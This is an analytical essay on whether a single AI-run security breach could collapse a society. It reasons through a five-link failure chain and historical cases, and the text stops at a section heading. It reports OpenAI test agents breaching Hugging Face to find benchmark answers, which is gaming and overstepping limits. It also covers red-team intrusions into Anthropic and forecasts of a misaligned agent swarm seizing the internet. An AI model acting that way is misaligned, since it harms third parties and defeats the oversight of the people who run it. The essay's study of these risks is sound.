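# Could one security breach by an AI system collapse a society? Failure chains and historical base rates

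## What counts as a breach, a collapse and a base rate

Electricity, water, payments and hospitals in most countries depend on computers, and criminals and governments have been breaking into such computers for decades. AI systems can now do much of the work of breaking in themselves, so people fear that a single breach by an AI system could collapse a whole society. Judging that fear requires engineering, because a fault would have to spread from one computer to a country's food and water. It also requires history, because the closest thing to a test is how societies fared after severe shocks in the past.

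The strong form of the claim is that one breach is enough to collapse a society that was working beforehand. In a weaker form, the breach starts a disaster that kills people and costs a great deal of money, but the country recovers. In the weakest form, the breach adds to a decline already under way.

Serious writers have raised versions of this fear. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*, an essay about a model from the AI company Anthropic, warns that AI able to find unknown software flaws could sabotage banking systems and government networks without human direction. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a widespread attack could devastate American daily life, though its title assumes the country would survive. The strong form of the fear, that one breach could collapse a society, requires several more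 steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that each step in such a pathway needs its own evidence, so proof that AI can break into systems widely would not show that a country would fail to recover.

### The vocabulary, in a block of flats

A *breach* is unauthorised access to a computer system, here by an AI system acting on its own or for someone. A stranger who guesses a tenant's email password and logs in has committed a breach. A *botnet* is a large set of hijacked computers under one controller, such as every doorbell camera in a street, hijacked without the owners noticing. *Operational technology* means computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. Breaking into a caretaker's office computer exposes the rent records, but breaking into the computer that runs the boiler and lifts can leave people cold or stuck.

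A *single point of failure* is a component whose loss alone stops the whole system that depends on it, such as the only water pump in a block of flats. *Common-mode failure* means that many components fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or an attacker, as when one bad update jams every electronic lock of the same make. Spare locks of that make would not help. In a *cascade*, each failure causes the next, as when the boiler stops, the pipes freeze and burst, and the water floods the fuse room. *Systemic failure* is the loss of the whole system's function, as when the building can no longer house anybody, rather than the loss of a part, such as the heating in one flat.

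A *black start* is the restarting of a dead power grid without electricity from outside it. *Person-days of outage* are the number of people without power multiplied by the number of days they lacked it. Thirty people without power for one day and one person without power for thirty days both come to thirty person-days, although the one person is much worse off, so the duration should be given alongside the total.

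The remaining terms concern counting. A *base rate* is how often an event has happened, per case or per year, in a defined set of past cases, called the *reference class*. If pipes burst last year in one of a building's fifty flats, the base rate is 2 per cent a year. If we count only the flats with old pipes, the rate is much higher, though the building is the same. In a *heavy-tailed distribution*, rare, very large events account for much of the total. For example, the building's insurer may pay for broken windows most years, then pay more for one fire than for all the windows together. An average from the years without a fire would underestimate the insurer's future costs.

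### Tight coupling

Whether a fault stays small depends a good deal on how much time people have to step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow called systems that leave almost no time "tightly coupled", a term from mechanics. Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, as quoted in Hidden Cove's *When Accidents Are Normal*, explains it as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs of tight coupling as work that cannot wait, steps in a fixed order, only one method of reaching the goal, and no buffers except those designed in advance. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failed component from the rest. In a loosely coupled system such as a university, another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

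Perrow distinguishes coupling from complexity, by which he means interactions that nobody foresaw. A complex, tightly coupled system will sooner or later have an accident that its safeguards fail to stop, and Perrow calls such an accident "normal", however rare it is. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, four faults coincided. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. But the faults interacted to produce misleading readings that hid the problem, and the plant was so tightly coupled that the operators had no time to work it out. They did what their training prescribed, and more than half the core melted.

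Perrow drew a more encouraging lesson from the start of the year 2000, when many people feared that date errors would stop computers everywhere. Cash machines, traffic lights and many power plants had failures, but the failures did not spread. A system can be tightly coupled internally but only loosely coupled to its neighbours. Perrow acknowledges that this was not a clean test, because engineers had made extensive repairs beforehand and people around the world were watching for trouble. Defenders would not have these advantages in a surprise attack.

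### A scale of severity

Money is a usable measure for all but the worst outcome.

| Tier | Rough size | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Local disruption | Below $10 billion | One firm, city or industry stops for days or weeks, and the rest of the country carries on |
| $10 billion event | $10 billion to $100 billion | Organisations across several industries or countries lose business for weeks |
| $100 billion event | $100 billion and above | Services fail across a large economy, possibly with many deaths, while government still functions |
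| Societal collapse | No money figure fits | More than half of a country's people lose order and necessities, and the loss lasts for years |

The attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover belongs in the lowest tier. It shut the firm's assembly lines, harmed more than 5,000 other organisations and caused a loss of about $2.5 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that grades British incidents from 1 to 5, made it a category 3. Category 5 begins at £5 billion (under $7 billion), with more than 136,000 organisations affected, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). The centre's highest grade therefore starts below the second tier in the table. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, forecasts a botnet that causes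 "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", which would put it in the third tier. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of one per cent of annual US output. A rich country can absorb that if the damage is financial and does not cut off drinking water.

The British government's risk register also counts deaths. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that in an earlier edition the top grade, "catastrophic", meant tens of billions of pounds in damage and more than 1,000 deaths. Covid-19 passed both marks in Britain without ending British society, so an event can be officially "catastrophic" and still fall well short of collapse. The government graded cyber attacks on infrastructure as "moderate", which Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* explains as up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of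 pounds. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national power cut as low likelihood and catastrophic impact, with a "domino effect" on water, communications and transport. British officials seem to expect a typical attack on infrastructure to fall far short of a national blackout.

### Collapse, and why extinction is a separate question

The best-known definition of collapse comes from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, whose *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) describes it as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here includes specialised work, social ranks, central control and the movement of goods and information. A level is "established" if the society had maintained it, or been building towards it, for more than one or two generations. A loss is "rapid" if it takes no more than a few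 decades. Tainter classes slower or milder losses as weakness and decline.

UBC's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* objects that a definition based on flattened hierarchies would count the end of the colonial empires, which most people would celebrate, as a collapse. It instead describes collapse as the loss of a collective capacity to meet basic needs. For judging what a breach could do, it makes sense to combine Tainter's emphasis on speed with this focus on needs, and define *societal collapse* as a rapid and lasting loss of a society's ability to keep order and supply most of its people with necessities.

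The word "lasting" excludes some terrible episodes, such as Istanbul in 1918, because the city recovered. Tainter quotes an eyewitness to conditions there after about three weeks without a functioning civil authority: failing electricity, abandoned trams, unsafe water, corpses at street corners and police living on blackmail. The order of events was also different. The strong claim about AI is that failed services would lead to failed authority, but in Istanbul the authorities stopped working before the services failed.

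Extinction would need yet another mechanism. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live scattered across the globe and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked institutions everywhere would still have to reach every survivor to cause extinction. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, suggest separating extinction risk from existential risk, a wider term that also covers the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. The collapse of a single country would be dreadful for its people but could be neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe.

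### The claim as five links

For one breach to end a society by way of its infrastructure, five things have to happen:

1. The intrusion succeeds widely (A₁).
2. It stops essential services (A₂).
3. Failure spreads between sectors (A₃).
4. The outage outlasts reserves and repair (A₄).
5. Social order fails and does not return (A₅).

The probability that all five happen is

P(A₁ and A₂ and A₃ and A₄ and A₅) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × P(A₄ | A₁, A₂, A₃) × P(A₅ | A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄)

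where the upright bar means "given that". This is the ordinary multiplication rule, and it holds for any events whatever. The unit needs stating, since a probability per breach and a probability per year are different quantities. And the product covers this route only; a breach that set off a war would need a chain of its own.

The tempting shortcut is to estimate each link by itself and multiply P(A₁) × P(A₂) × P(A₃) × P(A₄) × P(A₅). That is correct only if the links are independent, meaning that one link coming true leaves the chance of the others unchanged. For the first two links the shortcut misses the true figure by

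P(A₁) × [P(A₂ | A₁) − P(A₂)]

which is positive whenever a wide intrusion makes a stoppage more likely, as it surely does. Over five links the error can become enormous. Take an extreme case, in which some bad state of the world has probability *s*. In that state every link comes true, and otherwise none does. Each link taken alone has probability *s*, and so does the whole chain, but the shortcut gives *s*⁵. The true probability is 1/*s*⁴ times as large, so the rarer the bad state, the worse the mistake.

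Real links will be less rigidly tied than that, but they share causes. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that former US defence secretary Leon Panetta worries that AI tools will help adversaries cut the power and perhaps disable the backup systems. One attacker would then be working on the second and fourth links at once. Repair crews also need telephones and fuel, which the third link may already have cut off. Most power cuts end quickly, so the chance that an ordinary outage outlasts repair is a poor estimate of the chance after a deliberate attack.

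Dependence between steps can also work in society's favour. A wide intrusion is hard to miss, and alarmed operators may disconnect equipment or run it by hand, which makes the later steps less likely. If the attacker plans for recovery efforts as well as disruption, the harmful kind of dependence probably dominates. Sceptics who split the story into many steps and multiply small probabilities are therefore prone to underestimating the risk, while believers tend to overestimate it by treating the steps as a single vivid story without multiplying their probabilities.

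### Trigger and cause

A dangerous failure becomes a disaster only when other conditions are present, so a base rate should also count the failures that did not end in disaster. Perrow describes a cloud of explosive vapour over a Florida suburb, large enough to destroy it, which did not explode because it was night and no car came past to ignite it. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 4,000 people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None led to a similar disaster because the other conditions at Bhopal were missing: the wind, the crowded and flimsy housing nearby, and the lack of warning. Perrow complains that investigators look for conditions A and B at the plant that had the accident but never visit the plants that had A and B and no accident.

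Tainter applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Complex societies "routinely withstand catastrophes without collapsing", so when one does fall after an earthquake or a plague, we need to explain why that society could not withstand it. He reports one possible explanation from a 1979 paper by Phillips. Phillips argues that young states spend much of their wealth on projects like monuments, which they can suspend in an emergency. Older states have committed nearly everything to permanent institutions, so a revolt they would once have put down easily can trigger a collapse whose underlying cause is the lack of reserves. Beard and colleagues take much the same view, drawing on a survey of collapse theories by Sabin Roman, a contributor to their book. They hold that outside shocks do not fully explain a collapse without the internal weaknesses that made the society vulnerable.

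One test is whether the society would have survived without the breach. If another shock would soon have brought it down, the breach was only a trigger, and the weak form of the claim applies. The strong form requires a breach that would bring down a reasonably healthy society.

People who expect catastrophe can rightly reply that base rates from accidents are too low for attacks. The Florida suburb survived because nothing ignited the cloud, but an attacker can supply thousands of sparks and, unlike a passing car, can wait until the cloud is over the houses. The size of the underestimate depends on how well the attacker can recognise a society's weak moments and how long those moments last.

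## How far an AI-run intrusion can spread

Criminals break into companies every day, and the rest of the country rarely notices. But the first of the five links requires an intrusion that succeeds across a large part of a country's computers. How far an intrusion spreads depends on the attacker's skill and on the computers themselves.

### What sets the reach

The number of machines that share a flaw limits what an attacker can do with it. Even a skilled attacker can reach only ten offices through a flaw in a program that ten offices run. But discovering one flaw in software that half the country runs can give an attacker access to millions of machines, which can fail together from the same cause (a common-mode failure).

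Below that ceiling, attackers and defenders race each other. Once defenders learn of a flaw they patch it, which means installing a corrected version of the software, and a patched machine drops out of reach. Suppose the attacker breaks into the machines still exposed at a rate of *a* per day, while defenders patch them at a rate of *p* per day. The share of machines that the attacker ends up with is

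a / (a + p)

With rates of 5 per cent for the attacker and 15 per cent for the defenders, the attacker gets a quarter of the machines. That share rises to 57 per cent if only the attacker becomes four times as fast, but stays at a quarter if both sides do. AI that helped attack and defence equally would therefore not change how far an attack spreads.

An attacker who finds a flaw that nobody else knows about, called a zero-day, also gets a head start. With *T* days before patching begins, the share becomes

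1 − e^(−aT) × p / (a + p)

At the original rates, a ten-day head start raises the attacker's share from 25 to about 55 per cent, almost as much as the fourfold gain in speed did. The model is crude because it treats all machines alike and gives defenders no way to remove an intruder. But it shows why AI that discovers unknown flaws worries people at least as much as AI that attacks quickly.

Attackers already exploit known flaws quickly. The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that attackers hit 88 per cent of known flaws within two days, though that figure presumably excludes the many published flaws nobody ever attacks. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had warned that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws to a pace organisations could not match.

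Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws, but they then have to install the fixes, and rushing this can cause failures. In *The AI cyber threat is already here*, a Financial Times article, Wilson (2026) describes organisations that find bugs faster than their systems can absorb the repairs. US officials blamed defenders' rush to update software for outages in November that blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries and grounded all US air traffic.

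How far an intrusion spreads also depends on what the hijacked machine connects to. Intruders usually start in office networks. If a water company keeps its office computers separate from the operational technology that runs its pumps, it may lose its email while the pumps keep working. The separation is often incomplete. Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026), a briefing for industrial sites, warns that intruders who start in the office can reach the remote-access connections that lead towards the plant.

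An AI attacker also has to pay for computing power, a cost few attackers had to consider before AI. An *AI agent* is a model that pursues a task through many steps, running commands and reading the results, and it occupies expensive chips for as long as it runs.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

The best-documented intrusion by AI agents hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. OpenAI was testing its agents on a difficult set of hacking problems, and they looked for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

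OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the test. About 1,200 of them made contact with one another and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Those counts come from an outside investigation involving METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models. Before METR reported, people thought only one or two agents had taken part in the attack, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

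The attack lasted about four and a half days, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, and most of the activity took place in a single day. The Washington Examiner gives six days, which does not fit the times in Hugging Face's log. The attack stopped after the security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI later deactivated the most capable model involved, an internal prototype, and closed it to researchers.

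The agents took about 17,600 actions, or only about 25 per attacking agent. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of these actions failed. The agents got in by trying many things and quickly replacing whatever did not work, with a patience that human attackers can rarely match.

The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the keys and passwords its services use. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets, and it checked the software it distributes and found it clean. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into four accounts on four public services in all, but it found nothing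 else as severe as the Hugging Face breach.

How reassuring the small amount of damage is depends on the reason for it. Hugging Face supplies many other organisations, so an attacker who had altered its public files might have reached many of its users. The agents had no reason to do this because they were after test answers. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face engineer, Adrien Carreira, who noticed that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out. An attacker intent on damage would have left that setting off. The incident therefore provides much more evidence about how far agents can get than about how much harm they could do once there.

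Hugging Face also used AI in its defence. Its automated monitoring flagged the intrusion, and AI models then sorted through the attack log in hours, when people would have needed days. The first models the company tried, from Anthropic, refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. Such safeguards can slow defenders without hindering an attacker who runs an unrestricted model. In terms of the race, they lower *p* and leave *a* unchanged.

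### Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026

Three months later Cathedral, a security start-up with far fewer resources than OpenAI, got into Anthropic. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded the firm months earlier. Cathedral said its agents found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. It was working under an Anthropic program that lets outsiders test the company's systems and report what they find.

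The agents came in through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, personnel and IT work. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, some of them about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and they are the most valuable thing an AI company owns.

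The two companies disagree about how impressive the intrusion was. In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Tangermann (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and turned to a supplier's. If so, the 12-hour figure excludes those failed attempts. Anthropic also says that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it shut off access the same day, and that Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, as good practice requires.

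Because the test stopped early, it doesn't show whether the weights were within reach. Neither the tester nor Anthropic disputes that the agents got in through ordinary office software. Anthropic spends heavily on security, and many less careful companies also run such software.

### What AI attackers can do now

In September 2025, attackers whom Anthropic identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model to attempt intrusions into roughly 30 targets and succeeded in a small number of cases, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Reveals it Detected and Stymied a Recent Cyber Breach*. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests built around a fictional scenario. PBS reported that two of the three told Anthropic they had not noticed. The models got in through weak passwords and other basic lapses, so the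 episode is evidence of weak security at least as much as of the models' skill.

Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted in April because it was so good at finding security flaws, provides stronger evidence of skill. In an exercise with US intelligence agencies, it found flaws in highly secure government systems within hours. An American official stressed that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time, according to an Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7. Finding a flaw, exploiting it, and then keeping control of a machine are separate achievements, and reports of AI hacking often don't distinguish between them.

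Spreading from one victim to the next is a further step. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers at Calif used AI models to help build a *worm*, a program that copies itself from victim to victim. The worm could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat, read private messages and pass itself on to the victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Of all the results from 2026, this one comes closest to meeting the requirements of the first link, because each new victim's contacts give the worm a route to more victims.

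Orange Cyberdefense, a French security firm, tracks extortion attacks, in which hackers steal data to sell or hold to ransom. Wilson reports that its count rose from about 1,500 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2025, and reached 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the attackers may have used AI tools, but Orange found no attack that AI had run by itself. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, says most criminals have little reason to pay for more sophisticated methods because they can get in free by tricking somebody into giving up a password.

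Orange's figures stop in September, and attacks may already be changing. In December the FBI warned of a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" against government and critical infrastructure (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Monitum OT says these campaigns began by October. The tools automate the steps from scouting a target to stealing its data, but people still direct them. The FBI wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically, presumably because waiting for a human to approve every step would take too long.

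### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Anthropic chief Amodei saw the Hugging Face attack as a near miss. He wrote in September 2026 that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that a more capable swarm of agents with a similar level of misalignment (pursuing aims their makers did not intend) could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet and hold it as a lasting botnet, perhaps at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, with worse to come if AI grew more powerful without guardrails.

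Amodei gives two reasons for the forecast. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it now helps to build its successors, so the abilities that the July swarm lacked may arrive soon. He also says the misbehaviour was not limited to OpenAI, since similar though milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The forecast covers what a swarm could do, and Amodei does not say how likely one is to do it. Nobody can check the forecast yet, because its window runs from March to September 2027.

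Many security specialists thought it far-fetched. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. In the terms used above, each flaw has its own ceiling, far below the whole internet. This objection is good against an attacker with one flaw but weaker against an attacker with thousands, and Fortune reported that Mythos had found thousands across hundreds of software systems. Diversity would still slow such an attacker, since each flaw needs its own working attack and sets off its own round of patching.

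Cost is the next difficulty. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that a traditional botnet costs little to keep running, whereas an AI swarm needs models and computing power for as long as it runs. If each organisation took as many agents to attack as Hugging Face did, attacking 10,000 at once would take roughly seven million agents.

But once agents have found a flaw that many organisations share, they can reuse it against each one at little extra cost. Ordinary software can then control the hijacked machines, so a worm like the one from Calif needs no AI model on each victim's device. The expense of running models therefore limits attacks that need new reasoning for each target much more than attacks on something many targets share.

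Rob T. Lee also noted that a company selling access to a model can watch for abuse and cut the attacker off, a "leash" that nobody ever had on a botnet. This works only if the company notices the abuse. In the July incident, OpenAI owned the models, the test and the computers, and could have stopped its agents at any moment. But according to a Reuters report cited by Forlini, it realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had gone public on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. Attackers can also avoid suppliers by running open models themselves, though they then have to pay for the computing. Anthropic has seen some do this after running into Claude's safeguards.

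OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test with their safety filters switched off, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a model sold to the public would do. I would not give this too much weight.

Attackers who run open models also work without filters, and AI companies run tests like this one on their strongest models before giving outsiders access.

Greg Notch of the security firm Expel complained more broadly that anyone can invent a disaster if they don't have to show how to get "from the concept to reality". This is a fair criticism, because Amodei's essay moves from one breached company to the entire internet without describing the steps between.

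The best defense of Amodei's claim is that an intrusion could do most of the damage without reaching the entire internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. A supplier's customers may run different kinds of machines, but they all accept its updates, so diversity protects them much less. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread this way, and PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that surfaced in October 2026 in the language behind most websites, showed how much can depend on one piece of software. An intrusion on this scale seems quite plausible within Amodei's time frame. It would satisfy the first link in the failure chain, but it could cost a great deal of money without shutting down physical infrastructure such as pumps.

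### From access to physical effect

Attacks on utilities have also begun to involve AI. In August 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies warned that hackers using attack programs written by AI posed an "active threat" to industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and monitor processes. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agencies saw this as an "evolution" in the attackers' abilities. Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, has also described an AI-assisted intrusion into a Mexican water utility.

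The physical effects have been modest. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that hackers altered the water pressure in some American towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. In Britain, the Telegraph reported that hackers backed by Iran had forced a power plant to shut down for four days, with no effect on the country's wider supply. The evidence that AI played a part in the British attack is indirect. One specialist had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents.

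Cyberattacks rarely have physical effects. The security company Waterfall counted 57 that did worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Orange counted 7,100 extortion attacks in the same year, or about 125 for every attack with physical consequences. The two firms count different things, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that stealing from a company is much easier than interfering with its machinery.

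Expertise explains much of the gap. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare, and its makers tested it on a physical replica of the Iranian centrifuges. Even lesser attacks used to require someone to obtain the equipment or study its manuals. AI can now supply much of that knowledge, and Wilson reports that experts think AI has so far shifted the balance towards attackers more in operational technology than anywhere else.

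An attacker who can send commands to a pump still has to know which commands would do lasting harm in that particular plant, and the staff may notice and take over by hand. But plants share equipment, and one common type of controller played a key part in the attacks on American water systems. In 2026, hackers spoiled food in many places at once by turning up the temperature on hundreds of supermarket freezers across Europe. Whether or not AI helped, the freezer attack shows that a physical effect can be widespread and still fall far short of a national emergency.

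Robert Lee, who runs Dragos and is not the Lee of the SANS Institute, thinks that talk of worst cases distracts from attacks already under way. Lee told the Financial Times that the danger is "worse than most people realise", though not as bad as people like to imagine. Asked about the defenders' prospects, Lee said, "Can we win? Yes. Are we going to? No." Lee sells industrial security and has an interest in raising alarm, but does not endorse Amodei's forecast, even though doing so would serve the same interest.

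Lee, the Dragos chief, is more concerned about intruders who have not yet done anything. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Lee warns that state-backed attackers are already inside industrial systems and studying how the physical processes work. TechTarget reports that several such groups, working independently, have moved on from looking around to learning how to disrupt what they find. Governments have good reason to save these abilities for a war. Hutchins suspects that China, Russia and the United States are stockpiling their best attacks, and warns that "we don't really see what they have, only what they use". Past physical damage may therefore have been limited more by the restraint of the most capable attackers than by what they can reach.

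## Services that many others depend on

An attacker who cannot control a water company's pumps may still be able to stop the services that the company and its customers rely on. Banks, airlines, hospitals and utilities rent computing from the same few companies and run much of the same software. The second link in the chain is whether a wide intrusion would stop essential services. That depends partly on whether modern societies have digital single points of failure.

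A service that many others depend on can take three forms. A single supplier may serve many customers, as Amazon does by renting out computing power. A single program may run on machines everywhere, so that one bad update breaks them all. Or a component may be hidden inside many products, so that people learn they depend on it only when it fails.

In Allianz Commercial's *Cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), Michael Bruch, a risk consultant at the insurer, calls reliance on a few technology companies a new kind of "monopoly risk". Concentration need not increase the average amount of disruption, though. Suppose one supplier serves every hospital in a country and has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If ten equally reliable suppliers share the hospitals instead, each hospital still faces a 1 per cent risk. But the chance that every hospital loses service in the same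 year falls from 1 in 100 to

0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰

provided that the suppliers fail independently. If all ten use the same faulty component, most of that protection disappears. Counting suppliers is therefore not much use without knowing what they have in common.

### Amazon's missing address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power from clusters of data centres that it calls regions. A fault in its northern Virginia region on the night of 19 October 2025 affected more than 1,000 companies, by Allianz Commercial's count. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack and Snapchat among them.

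The trouble began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in an internet directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* explains that one program wrote new versions of the directory entry, and three copies of a second program, kept in separate locations for safety, installed them. That night one copy was running unusually slowly. After it checked the age of its version, another copy installed a much newer one and began deleting old versions. The slow copy did not check again before replacing the new version with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that version too, leaving DynamoDB with no address.

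Perrow would probably have called this a normal accident. Two safeguards, the spare copies and the clean-up, interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, and the automation could not undo the result.

Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the address in under three. The outage continued for almost twelve more hours because other systems had fallen behind. AWS manages its physical servers through short-term "leases", and many had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. There were so many to renew that the new leases expired before the system could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers cut the incoming work and restarted machines a few at a time. Later, automatic health checks wrongly flagged working equipment as broken and removed it from service, until engineers switched off the automatic removal. The outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours in total,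 though some customers' databases stayed unavailable until the following morning.

The boundary between regions limited the fault's spread. Servers already running in Virginia kept running, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could use those copies. But for about an hour and a half, some customers in every region could not query one type of database because their identity checks went through Virginia.

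AWS afterwards switched off the faulty automation worldwide, which suggests that other regions were running the same flawed program. An attacker who understood the flaw might have triggered it in several regions at once. Engineers would then have had to make the same repairs in each region while the attacker tried to stop them.

### One bad file on 8.5 million computers

The security firm CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for intruders. It runs at the deepest level of Windows, where attackers cannot easily switch it off. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a small data file containing an error that crashed both the software and Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The disruption was greater than that share suggests because CrowdStrike's customers include many airlines, hospitals and banks.

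CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected the machines that had not yet received it. The others crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction. Somebody had to start most of them in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, which also required a long recovery key if the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike said that more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were running again six days later. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights and took about five days to recover, much longer than its main rivals.

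Estimates of the loss from the CrowdStrike failure differ by a factor of three. Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* reports $5.4 billion from the analytics firm Parametrix and a "best estimate" of $1.7 billion from its competitor Cyence. Johansmeyer prefers the lower figure, partly because the higher one would make the failure costlier than the WannaCry worm. This is a weak reason, since WannaCry hit a few hundred thousand computers and CrowdStrike's file hit millions. Johansmeyer's conversations with insurers are better evidence for the lower figure. Johansmeyer puts the total cost of large cyber events from 1998 to 2024 at $326.4 billion. On either estimate, the CrowdStrike loss belongs in the lowest severity tier.

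CrowdStrike's mistake was about as benign as a failure of this size could be. The company wanted to fix it and told customers how, and the crash left their data intact. An attacker in control of the same update system would not have helped customers recover or left their data intact.

### NotPetya, the deliberate version

Most businesses in Ukraine used an accounting program called M.E.Doc to file their taxes. In 2017 hackers broke into the small Ukrainian company that made it and gained control of the program's updates. The American and British governments later identified the hackers as Russian military intelligence. On 27 June, the eve of a Ukrainian public holiday, the hackers began using the updates to send M.E.Doc's customers a destructive program that researchers named NotPetya.

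NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but the attackers had no way to unlock the files even if the victim paid. Once inside an organisation, it spread without human help by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, and by collecting passwords from each machine it reached to log in to others. A single unpatched computer could therefore expose a whole network of patched ones.

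Ukraine suffered most. One minister estimated that the attack had wiped a tenth of the country's computers. It hit ministries, banks, hospitals, the postal service and Kyiv's main airport, and staff at Chernobyl had to monitor radiation by hand. Power companies lost office computers, but the electricity stayed on.

The program spread beyond Ukraine through the private networks of multinational firms, and a firm needed only one office in the country to be exposed. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. Meanwhile, its staff booked cargo by telephone, on paper and through personal messaging accounts, and its chairman later said that volumes had fallen by only 20 per cent. Maersk also lost all but one copy of the central directory that controlled access to its network. The remaining copy was in Ghana, where a power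 cut had happened to disconnect the machine before the attack.

The drug maker Merck and the delivery firm FedEx each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Nuance, whose software many hospitals used to transcribe doctors' notes, lost $90 million, according to Johansmeyer. The White House put the worldwide total at $10 billion, on the border between the two lowest tiers.

Nobody stopped NotPetya the way Hutchins had stopped WannaCry a month earlier. It destroyed what it could reach within hours, but it could not easily spread to organisations with no connection to an infected one, because it mostly searched local and private networks. Its makers could have made it search the wider internet as well.

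This case comes closest to testing the strong claim. A capable state deliberately destroyed computers across Ukraine through a program that most of the country's businesses used. Ukraine was already at war in the east, but its government and power supply kept working. The test was incomplete because the attack wiped office computers rather than operational technology, and the attackers did not strike again while Ukraine was rebuilding.

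### A company few patients had heard of

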